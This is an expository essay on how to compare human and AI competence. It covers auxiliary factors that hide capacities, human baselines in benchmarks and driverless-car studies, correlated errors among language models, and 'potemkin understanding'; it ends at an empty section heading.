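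A fair comparison of people and AI systems sometimes needs different test materials for each. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Classifiers' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually, but the experimenters had selected those patches by testing people. When other researchers selected patches by testing classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply too, so the earlier gradual decline may not show that classifiers recognise things in a fundamentally different way.

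One of Firestone's examples is less convincing. Many classifiers label cats with the texture of elephant skin "elephant". After researchers trained classifiers on pictures in which texture was useless, the classifiers labeled such cats "cat", and Firestone concludes that they could have used shape all along. But the new training changed the networks. English speakers who know no Mandarin, Firestone's own example of people who lack a competence, could also acquire it with enough lessons. The retraining shows that networks of this type can learn to use shape, not that the original networks had the capacity and didn't use it.

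### Failures that survive a fair test

Fair tests can also confirm that a capacity is missing. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers does not learn to speak, but that might be because its vocal tract is unsuitable. Researchers taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who grew up in a human household. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. His vocal tract could not explain this failure, so the failure was much better evidence that he lacked the capacity for language.

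Firestone's example from machines is a study in which nine image networks, trained to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, all performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Human limitations could not explain the gap, because people did better. People and networks chose between the same two answers. The task also did not seem to favour people in particular, since ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar ones.

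The researchers who ran that study attributed the failure to the networks' *feedforward* design, in which signals pass in only one direction. But in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue that visual reasoning may not need feedback. The nine networks may still have lacked the capacity, but their failure is weaker evidence that every feedforward network must lack it.

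Anyone who claims that "it cannot" should therefore specify whether "it" is one set of weights, every network of a certain design, or an agent with its harness and tools. Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi but played reasonably well once their harness added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. The models were the same in both cases, so the ability to play belonged to the model and harness together.

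### Whether competence has to be knowledge

Firestone defines competence as a system's underlying knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf define it as computational capacity under ideal conditions, which is a different idea, because someone can accept that a pocket calculator has the capacity to add without saying that it knows any arithmetic. Their definition also supports fewer conclusions. If the shop's agent has the competence, in their sense, to keep refunds under €50, it doesn't follow that the agent knows the limit, so an €80 refund isn't necessarily a violation.

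Appealing to "ideal conditions" might bring back the question of what a system knows. With unlimited time and a helper correcting every step, almost any system would meet almost any standard, so we have to distinguish conditions that let a system use a capacity from conditions that supply the capacity. For a student in an exam, we do this by asking what she knows. Calming her nerves is fair because she still has to know the material, but handing her the answers isn't. For machines, Millière and Rathkopf instead ask whether the system's computations are general and flexible enough to handle new cases. A tester can check this without deciding what the system knows, as long as they choose the new cases and the permitted help in advance.

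In 2023, the linguist Roni Katzir rejected the distinction between competence and performance for language models. He argued that their behaviour directly reflects their competence, so their failures are failures of competence. A person who stumbles over a long sentence can recover with more time, but Katzir thought more time would not help a model. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, take him to mean that a model always computes the same probabilities from the same weights and text. That is true, but a model could still have a competence that its output doesn't show, just as a calculator with a broken display is predictable even though its adding circuit may work. Katzir's claim about time also no longer holds for models such as GPT-5, which propose fewer illegal chess moves when they can reason for longer.

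### Three things that can hide a capacity

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing capacity. They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models that this assumption leaves out.

*Task demands* are abilities that a test requires besides the one it is meant to measure. Such a demand explains a failure only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. Knowing chess notation, for example, is independent of the ability to play chess, since someone could play well without ever having seen it. A demand that people hardly notice may be hard for a model, so testers cannot rely on their own sense of what is easy.

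A model may also fail because of *limits on computation at answer time*. Theoretical work shows that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. A chain of thought gets round this limit, but it also gives the model text to work from, so it is hard to tell whether the extra computation or the text helps. Millière and Rathkopf separate the two effects with Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation many times before it writes anything. In one test sentence, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks". After more repetitions, it gave the correct answer, "glow sticks", the higher probability, although its weights were the same and it had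 written no intermediate steps.

The remaining factor is *interference between mechanisms*. A bilingual child may fail a vocabulary test in one language because the word from the other keeps coming to mind. Similarly, in small networks that learn a form of addition, memorised answers can still cause errors after a general method has formed.

Interference is harder to establish in a large language model. McCoy and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Newer reasoning models do much better, but the probability of the solution still affects their accuracy. GPT-4 might have had a sound method of decoding that was disrupted by a tendency to produce likely text, or it might have had no sound method and guessed likely sentences. The percentages are consistent with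 both explanations, which is why Millière and Rathkopf recommend examining a model's internal workings wherever possible.

### Unfamiliar methods

Critics sometimes deny that a machine has a capacity even when it succeeds, because it doesn't succeed in the human way. Millière and Rathkopf call this *mechanistic chauvinism*. They see no reason to deny that a network can add if it has a fully general method of addition, even one that no person uses.

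An opponent can reply that human thought is the right standard for judging language models, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a place to start looking, but they object to making it a requirement. They argue that if the definition of a capacity includes how human brains implement it, no experiment could show that a machine has it.

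The charge of chauvinism applies only where the unfamiliar method is general. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of patterns that each cover a narrow range of cases. A critic who therefore doubts that the models can add isn't necessarily biased against machines. If the patterns leave gaps, the models will get some sums wrong no matter how much help they have, and we would have the same doubt about a person who added that way.

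### Three disputes about language

Researchers debated these questions in detail between 2022 and 2024, using models that are now several generations old. We can infer little about current systems from those models' scores, but the arguments still apply.

The first dispute was about nested sentences, such as "The letters that the clerk beside the windows reads are long". The verb "reads" has to agree with "clerk", although "windows" is nearer, and "are" with "letters". In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this sort better than language models did. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no indication of what the task was. When he added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences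 with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

Another dispute was about how to test whether a model can tell good grammar from bad. Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 to judge sentences with unusual constructions, and in 2023 concluded that it showed "a critical lack of understanding even of high-frequency words". Hu and Levy objected that asking the model for a judgment tests both whether it distinguishes good sentences from bad ones and whether it can report the distinction.

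They separated the two with 735 pairs of sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For the direct measurement, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences, and counted the model as right if the grammatical one was more probable. For the others, they asked the model about the sentences, using three different wordings of the question. Across these and two simpler tasks on predicting words, the direct measurement nearly always gave the best results for the six models they tested. Models that were better than chance at answering questions also did better when they saw both sentences together than when they judged one alone. Hu and Levy concluded that a poor score on such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical distinction. Their prompts did not include worked examples, which might have narrowed the gap.

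A second exchange concerned 80 sentences that Dentella, with different co-authors, had asked several models to judge. The models had tended to answer "yes" whether or not a sentence was grammatical. In 2024, Hu and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the sentences, and reported high accuracy. Dentella's side replied that this held people and models to different standards, because the people had been giving judgments. This is a good reply if the question is whether models can judge grammar as people do. It is weaker against the claim that the models register the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, since a model with no trace of that difference could not consistently give grammatical sentences a higher probability than their ungrammatical counterparts.

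Outsiders can no longer repeat this comparison on many commercial models. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped giving users arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models. People who can only prompt a model can observe its failures but have fewer ways to find the causes.

The dispute over analogies began in 2023, when Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell then tried an alphabet in a scrambled order. If it began K, T, B, R, W, M, for example, KTB would become KTW, and TBR would become TBM. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues attributed the errors to difficulty with counting.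 The scrambled puzzles require a model to work out each letter's position, which the models of the time did unreliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

This excuse is less clear-cut than Lampinen's. Moving two places along an unfamiliar sequence is arguably part of seeing the analogy, in which case counting isn't a separate demand. People also have to keep track of positions, though they can look back at the scrambled alphabet as often as they like. The excuse is easier to test now that many systems can run code. If a system with a Python interpreter lists the positions correctly and still gets TBR wrong, counting is not the reason.

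### When an excuse can be tested

A critic can object that these factors could excuse any failure. If a model fails, its defenders can blame the prompt, then the time limit, then some hidden interference, and never admit that it lacks the capacity. The distinction between competence and performance can also be misused against models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) discusses its use to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistics, on the grounds that they capture only how people use language and not the competence behind it. If both sides can explain away any result that counts against them, no experiment can settle whether a model has the capacity.

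An excuse is worth taking seriously if it meets three conditions. Its defenders should name the factor they blame before they see the results, and say which items it will affect. Removing that factor should restore success without supplying the capacity being tested. And the excuse should apply equally to people.

Naming the factor beforehand lets us test the excuse. For example, if trouble with notation explained all of Claude Opus 4.6's illegal chess moves, they should have been about as common in familiar openings as in scattered positions, but they were not.

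The second condition excludes help that replaces the capacity being tested. A prompt may explain the answer format but may not contain the answer. The model may use a Python interpreter to count if the question is about analogy, but not if the question is whether it can count.

The third condition guards against bias in either direction. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", scoring other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Someone who attributes a student's wrong answer to tiredness, but takes the same answer from a model as proof that it lacks the capacity, is making this mistake. But someone defending the model who gives it ten attempts at a question and counts the best one should do the same for the student.

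Excusing an error, even correctly, does not make a system more reliable. If the shop's agent exceeds the refund limit only when its instructions are very long, it may well have the capacity to keep to the limit, but the shop will go on losing money until someone shortens the instructions.

Lampinen's explanation of the failures on nested sentences does well on these conditions. He proposed it after Lakretz and colleagues had published their results, so it explained those only after the fact. But it also made a prediction about his own experiment that could have failed, because the models might have kept choosing the wrong verbs after seeing the examples.

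The examples restored the models' success, but they may have either clarified the task or given the models a way to learn how to handle nesting. A few examples seem too few to learn that from scratch, and the models' success on more deeply nested sentences suggests that they were not just copying a pattern. A stricter test would use examples that show the task but contain no nested sentences. If the models improved just as much, they could not have learned nesting from the examples.

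The comparison was unequal from the start because the people had received more help than the models. Lampinen also reanalysed the earlier data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they first saw them. Anyone who took failure on those first attempts to show a missing capacity would have concluded that people cannot handle nested sentences either.

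## Using human error as a benchmark

The dispute over nested sentences began with an unfair comparison, but even a fair one can mislead if it relies on the wrong facts about people. A shop deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds may want to know *how often* its clerks get refunds wrong. That error rate can set a standard for the agent even if the agent's errors are nothing like the clerks'. An exam writer needs to know *what* students get wrong, so that a few well-chosen questions will catch everyone who has misunderstood the subject. But we may learn little from giving that exam to a machine that misunderstands the subject in ways no student does.

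### Which people, and under what conditions

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same task as the AI system. The choice of group affects how the system compares. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, response format and tools as the system. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that a sample of all ages and states of health would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, which could make "human-level" performance easier to reach.

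Neither sample would help the shop, whose alternative to the agent is a trained clerk. The baseline for deciding who or what should do a job should come from the people who would otherwise do it.

The way researchers summarise the results matters too. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out an unstated rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 members of the public and dropped candidate puzzles that fewer than two people had solved. People therefore "solved 100%" of the final puzzles, in the sense that at least two people solved each one. Individuals did much worse. They solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the researchers aggregated the results by puzzle. (A count that includes the discarded puzzles gives 62%.)

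A model that solved 70% would do better than people by one of these counts and worse by another. The best model listed in May 2025 scored 3%, which was worse than people by any of these counts.

Whether a puzzle meets the two-solver standard also depends on how many people try it. Suppose everyone has a 66% chance of solving any puzzle, independently of the others. If two people try a puzzle, both will solve it only 44% of the time. With five people, at least two will solve it 95% of the time, and with ten people, more than 99.9% of the time, even though each person's ability is the same. In ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each puzzle.

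*ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning by analogy, reports a similar gap. People averaged about 69%, while 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. One task relied on Kepler's second law of planetary motion. Only one of six participants solved it, and that person was familiar with the law. The other five may have reasoned just as well but not known the law.

Time, tools and payment also affect the result. Chollet and colleagues paid people \$115–150 for a 90-minute session and \$5 for each correct solution, so participants had a reason to try. According to *K-Bench* (2026), agents on RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of AI research tasks, outscored human experts when the limit was two hours but fell behind at eight hours, because people made better use of the extra time.

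*TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement in research and sets an especially high standard. At least two experts attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the baseline. The experts have the same AI coding assistant as the system but may not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can build other agents, and it let human participants use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The agent trailed the better of two people on most tasks, but some of those people's success may have been due to AI. People using AI are a sensible baseline for an employer whose staff already use such tools, but not for measuring what people can do alone.

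Readers can allow for these differences only if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part and how the human test differed from the model's. It also asks them to justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model.

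### Driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, sorted crashes into eleven groups and compared their rates with human benchmarks from police reports and state mileage figures. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly less frequent than the human benchmark.

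In 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, similarly found that Waymos had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

Like other comparisons of error rates, this one doesn't require assuming that the car believes or intends anything. Waymo's own comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so it doesn't require judging whether the car should have known better.

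Researchers who compare self-driving cars with human drivers have to choose which drivers to use. The average for all drivers includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that used two benchmarks. Compared with all drivers, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Against the tougher benchmark, drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%.

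The crash data are also limited because companies must report crashes to the American road safety regulator but not how many miles their cars drive, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* points out. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, which cannot show whether driverless cars crash less. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them rear-end collisions, while driverless cars have 30 over the same distance, 12 of them rear-end. Rear-end collisions then make up 40% of the driverless cars' crashes and only 20% of the human drivers', even though the driverless cars have fewer of them.

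### "People make errors too"

The crash figures support a careful version of a common argument for accepting AI systems:

1. People make errors at this task, and we let them do it anyway.
2. The system errs no more often than they do.
3. So we should let the system do it too.

In conversation, people often leave out the second step. Human errors show only that the human error rate is above zero, and the system's rate could be ten times higher. Even when both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because we care about more than how often errors occur.

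Some errors cost more than others. Suppose that in 1,000 refunds, clerks make 20 errors of €5 each and the agent makes five errors of €80 each. The agent errs a quarter as often but costs the shop €400 instead of €100. The studies of driverless cars partly deal with this problem by counting injuries separately.

We also accept human errors partly because safeguards help prevent and correct them. Clerks ask when they are unsure, a manager checks large refunds, customers can complain to someone, and a clerk who keeps getting refunds wrong may lose the job. An agent with the clerks' error rate but none of these safeguards would be less acceptable.

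A single system may also make the same error everywhere at once. Suppose a chain sends a new refund rule to its 100 branches. If each branch has its own clerk, who has a 1% chance of misreading the rule, on average one branch will get it wrong. If one agent with the same 1% chance serves every branch, there is a 99% chance that no branch gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all 100 do. The average number of errors is the same, but a chain that could easily absorb a mistake at one branch might not survive the same mistake at all 100.

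The opposite argument, that a system is unacceptable because it makes errors no person would make, has similar gaps. An odd error is a good reason to worry if the safeguards were designed to catch human errors and will miss it. But if driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, the oddness of their remaining crashes is a weak reason to prefer human drivers.

### When two reviewers make the same errors

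People often guard against errors by having a second reviewer check the work. This helps less when both reviewers miss the same things.

Suppose a company tests two reviewers on 1,000 faulty invoices, and each wrongly approves 50. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer will miss 5% of the 50 that the first one missed, so about 2.5 invoices will get past both. If they share 40 errors, 40 will. Each reviewer's error rate is 5% in both cases, so the cases differ only in error consistency.

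| Second reviewer | Invoices this reviewer misses | Invoices that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 50 | 2.5 |
| Half as reliable, independent errors | 100 | 5 |
| Equally accurate, 40 shared errors | 50 | 40 |

A second reviewer who misses twice as many invoices as the first, but mostly different ones, is a much better check than one who is as accurate as the first but misses nearly the same invoices.

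People's errors aren't fully independent either. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 invoices are hard, and each reviewer misses a random half of those and none of the others. Each still misses 50, but both miss about 25 of the same invoices, ten times the 2.5 expected under independence, even though they never spoke to each other. Anyone proposing to replace the second reviewer with an AI model should compare the model's overlap with the overlap between two real reviewers, not with the figure for independent errors.

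### Errors that AI models share

The obvious way to make AI reviewers independent is to use models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They took the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard, Helm, and 349 on another, run by HuggingFace. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

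When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random picking would produce agreement a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers took company and design into account. A model from Google and one from Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

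These figures aren't directly comparable with the 40 shared invoices, because they describe what happens when both models are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Chance is also a low standard, because exam writers design some wrong answers to be tempting, so people who answer wrongly probably agree more often than they would by picking at random. Where the answer key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the same "error", which may account for part of the link with accuracy.

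The overlap still matters in practice because developers often use one model to mark another's answers. If both models are wrong on 100 questions and agree on 60 of them, the marker will count those 60 wrong answers as right. Kim and colleagues found that models used in this way inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company.

In a simulation of job applications, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of that gap is legitimate, since every firm should turn down an applicant who can't do the job. But an applicant whom the models underrate in the same way gains little by applying to more firms.

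Newer models share errors too. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models judged definitions that researchers had altered to make them incorrect. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepted the same 78 altered definitions, each of which at least one model without reasoning had correctly rejected. One definition of "standby redundancy" no longer mentioned that the failure has to be in the primary component. The researchers admit that people would also find some of the alterations hard to spot.

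### Human misunderstandings and the validity of a test

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a short exam can reveal whether someone understands a subject. People could in theory misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but in practice they do so in only a few. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. So a few good questions can rule out all the usual misunderstandings.

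Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. (Stanley-Marbell and colleagues used the same symbol for a specification.) The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains every interpretation that a human might have. A *keystone set* $S$ is a smallest set of strings such that

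$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f=f^*.$$

No human who misunderstands the concept would get every question in the keystone set right. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets the whole keystone set right but its interpretation is not $f^*$. Each string it gets wrong is a *potemkin*. The name comes from the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

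Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only the three ways shown in the first three rows of this table. The last row shows an interpretation that no person has.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5-8-5 poem? | Is a 4-4-4 poem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | Yes | No | No |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | Yes | No |
| Any poem of three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
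| Any poem of three lines, unless the second has 8 syllables | Yes | No | Yes |

For people, the question about the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because the only people who answer no are those with the correct interpretation. A machine with the interpretation in the last row also answers no, but it then wrongly accepts the 4-4-4 poem, and that error is a potemkin.

Let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the set of interpretations that language models might have. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for models if $\mathcal{F}_l=\mathcal{F}_h$, meaning that models can misunderstand the concept in the same ways as people. This condition is stronger than necessary. Every interpretation in $\mathcal{F}_l$ only needs to be in $\mathcal{F}_h$, since a test that detects every human misunderstanding still works on a model prone to only some of them.

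### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to say whether examples were instances of the concept, generate new instances that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they became or stopped being instances. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly said they didn't rhyme.

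The *potemkin rate* measures how often a model failed on a concept it had defined correctly. Across all models, it was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

A model that guessed on the yes-or-no classification questions would get half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make guessing equal 1. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objected that the doubling made the results confusing, and halved all three rates to undo it. But the researchers had doubled only the classification rate, as their detailed results confirm. For example, Llama-3.3 generated one answer for each of nine game theory concepts and had an error rate of 0.56, which is 5 wrong out of 9, while half that rate would mean two and a half wrong answers.

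The researchers also tested whether models were self-consistent. Nine models, the original seven and two more, each generated examples and non-examples of the concepts, then classified their own items in a separate conversation. The *incoherence* score is twice the share of items that a model generated as one kind and classified as the other.

Another procedure started with exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them, and graded both its own answers and deliberately altered versions. The researchers counted unexpected grades as potemkins and treated the result as a lower bound, since a model may also wrongly approve its own bad answers. They doubled this rate too.

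| Measure | Published figure | Share wrong or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 0.28 |
| Generating | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Editing | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Incoherence | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Automated lower bound | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The averages cover large differences between models and between subjects. GPT-4o's incoherence score was 0.64, which means it contradicted itself on about a third of its examples. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, scored 0.03. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 22% of the generating tasks in game theory but on none in the psychology of bias.

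High incoherence is also a problem for the formal framework, which gives each model a single interpretation $f$. If GPT-4o produces a pair of words as an example of a slant rhyme and then classifies the pair as not being one, no single function describes both responses. The probability that a model treats a string as valid would be a more accurate description, but then a model could occasionally miss a question without having a settled misunderstanding.

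### Whether people would do better

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks as the models. Instead, they present selected failures that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. The omission affects both how the rates are interpreted and whether the failures count as potemkins, because the definition of a keystone refers to every way people misunderstand a concept. The LessWrong critic points out that students memorise definitions they can't apply. If even one student does this with "slant rhyme", a definition of slant rhyme isn't a keystone, and by the paper's definition the models' failures on that concept aren't potemkins.

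The researchers anticipated part of this objection. They added correct classifications to the keystone and checked whether models that passed the longer test then answered ten more questions correctly. The longer keystone helped only modestly. But ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard, since a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would meet it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

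We can answer the objection by replacing the framework's "no person" with a comparison of rates. People who define a concept correctly can usually apply it, and the question is whether models do so less often. The models classified about 72% of examples correctly after defining the concept. If people who gave equally good definitions classified 95% correctly, a good definition would be much weaker evidence about a model than about a person. If they classified 75% correctly, there would be little difference. The critic guesses that people would do better than the models, which seems plausible, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

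Some of the tasks might well be hard for people. One game theory task asked for a table of payoffs with nine outcomes, an exact number of which had to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. In some versions, no number could appear twice. Failure to construct such a table may reflect difficulty finding one that meets all the constraints rather than a misunderstanding of Pareto optimality, so the constraints could be an auxiliary factor.

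For the biases, models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists labelled each post, and the majority decided the right answer. By that standard, a psychologist outvoted two to one failed to apply a concept that he or she could surely define. The frequency of such splits would be a partial human baseline.

The automated procedure has a similar weakness. In one published example, a model wrote a question about two people, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but when it marked that answer, it did not agree. Mancoridis and colleagues count this as evidence that the model, as marker, misunderstood the concept. But people who know what a third cousin is also lose count of generations.

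The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and some later ones follow definitions very reliably. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used 1,244 questions in which the prompt gave a familiar word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. These models read the definition in the prompt, whereas the potemkin test requires models to supply it themselves. Still, the results weaken any general claim that language models can't apply a definition they are given.

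The 2026 study of software terms found a mismatch closer to the original ones. One altered definition of "demand paging", a way of managing a computer's memory, left out an essential element. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the missing element in its reasoning but still rated the incomplete definition as correct. Many people also read past missing words, so without a human baseline this example doesn't show a misunderstanding peculiar to machines either.

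### Understanding, or a licence to infer

Mancoridis and colleagues' mathematics doesn't depend on models lacking understanding, although calling potemkin understanding an "illusion of understanding" suggests that it does. The mathematics describes which strings a system marks as valid, and a system could do that without having beliefs. The framework tests whether success on some questions justifies expecting success on others. That inference is justified for people because of how people usually misunderstand things. If models misunderstand things differently, it isn't justified for them, whether they understand a great deal or nothing.

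To conclude that a model *doesn't understand* haiku, we would have to equate understanding a concept with having exactly the interpretation $f^*$. By that definition, a poet who misjudged one poem wouldn't understand haiku. Understanding can be defined in other ways, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same machine can have it on one account and lack it on another.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, explain why we might not be able to infer one of a language model's abilities from another. When a person explains something well, we can usually presume that they can also diagnose problems with it and predict what it will do. In a language model, many mechanisms of uneven reliability work in parallel to produce each answer, and those that produce a good definition may have little to do with those that classify examples.

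Queloz and Beckmann think we still need the word "understanding" and can't talk only about inferences. They imagine a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark isn't enough for her to decide, because the model may have reached it by shortcuts that fail on this patient. She needs to know whether the diagnosis depends on the causes of the disease or only on superficial cues, and in their view that amounts to asking whether the model understands the disease.

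Their argument is persuasive for cases like the doctor's, where no record of similar cases exists, but weaker where there is one. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another such sample. The shop's manager could likewise draw a random sample of ordinary refund requests, count the agent's errors, and predict its error rate on similar requests without asking what the agent understands.

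Looking inside a model can sometimes justify expectations about how it will perform beyond the cases tested. Queloz and Beckmann describe research on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that uses the same 28 artificial neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months. When asked which month comes eight months after June, it in effect adds 8 to 6, gets 14, and converts that to February. Because the two tasks share a mechanism, success at sums is some reason to expect success with months, provided the model actually uses the mechanism and nothing later in the calculation overrides it.

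Nobody has found a comparable link in the shop's agent between stating the €50 limit and keeping to it, so the manager would need to know how often agents that state the limit also keep to it.

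## What it is to know a rule

An agent might keep every refund under the €50 limit only because no customer has asked for more. Another might compare each amount with the limit before it pays. A third might state the limit when asked and then ignore it. People say "it knows the rule" in all three cases, but they mean something different in each.

*Conforming to* a rule is behaving as the rule requires. *Being guided by* a rule is behaving that way because an inner state encodes it. A falling stone conforms to the law of falling bodies but is not guided by it, because nothing inside the stone encodes that law. *Stating* a rule is being able to say what it is.

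### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, tells a story about Danish schoolboys learning English. One school uses an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and another uses a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. If the two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, the boys all end up speaking alike, and both grammars *fit* what every boy says, meaning that they describe it correctly. But each grammar *guides* only the boys who learned it, because it is a cause of how they speak. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, most of whom never learned either.

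Quine thought that a rule guides someone only if that person can state it, but the linguist Noam Chomsky thought that rules could also guide people who can't state them. As Millière recounts, Chomsky argued that people must use grammatical rules unconsciously, because they can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. If he was right, there is a fact about which of two equivalent grammars a native speaker uses, even if she has never heard of either.

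Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what could count as evidence for it. If two grammars allow the same sentences, data on which sentences people accept cannot favour either grammar. Asking people directly doesn't help either. If one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC, a linguist who asks a speaker which division is real doesn't yet know how to interpret the question. Quine allowed that other behaviour might help, such as a readiness to make some inferences and not others. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that Chomsky is generally thought to have answered these objections, but King disagrees.

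### One inner state for many cases

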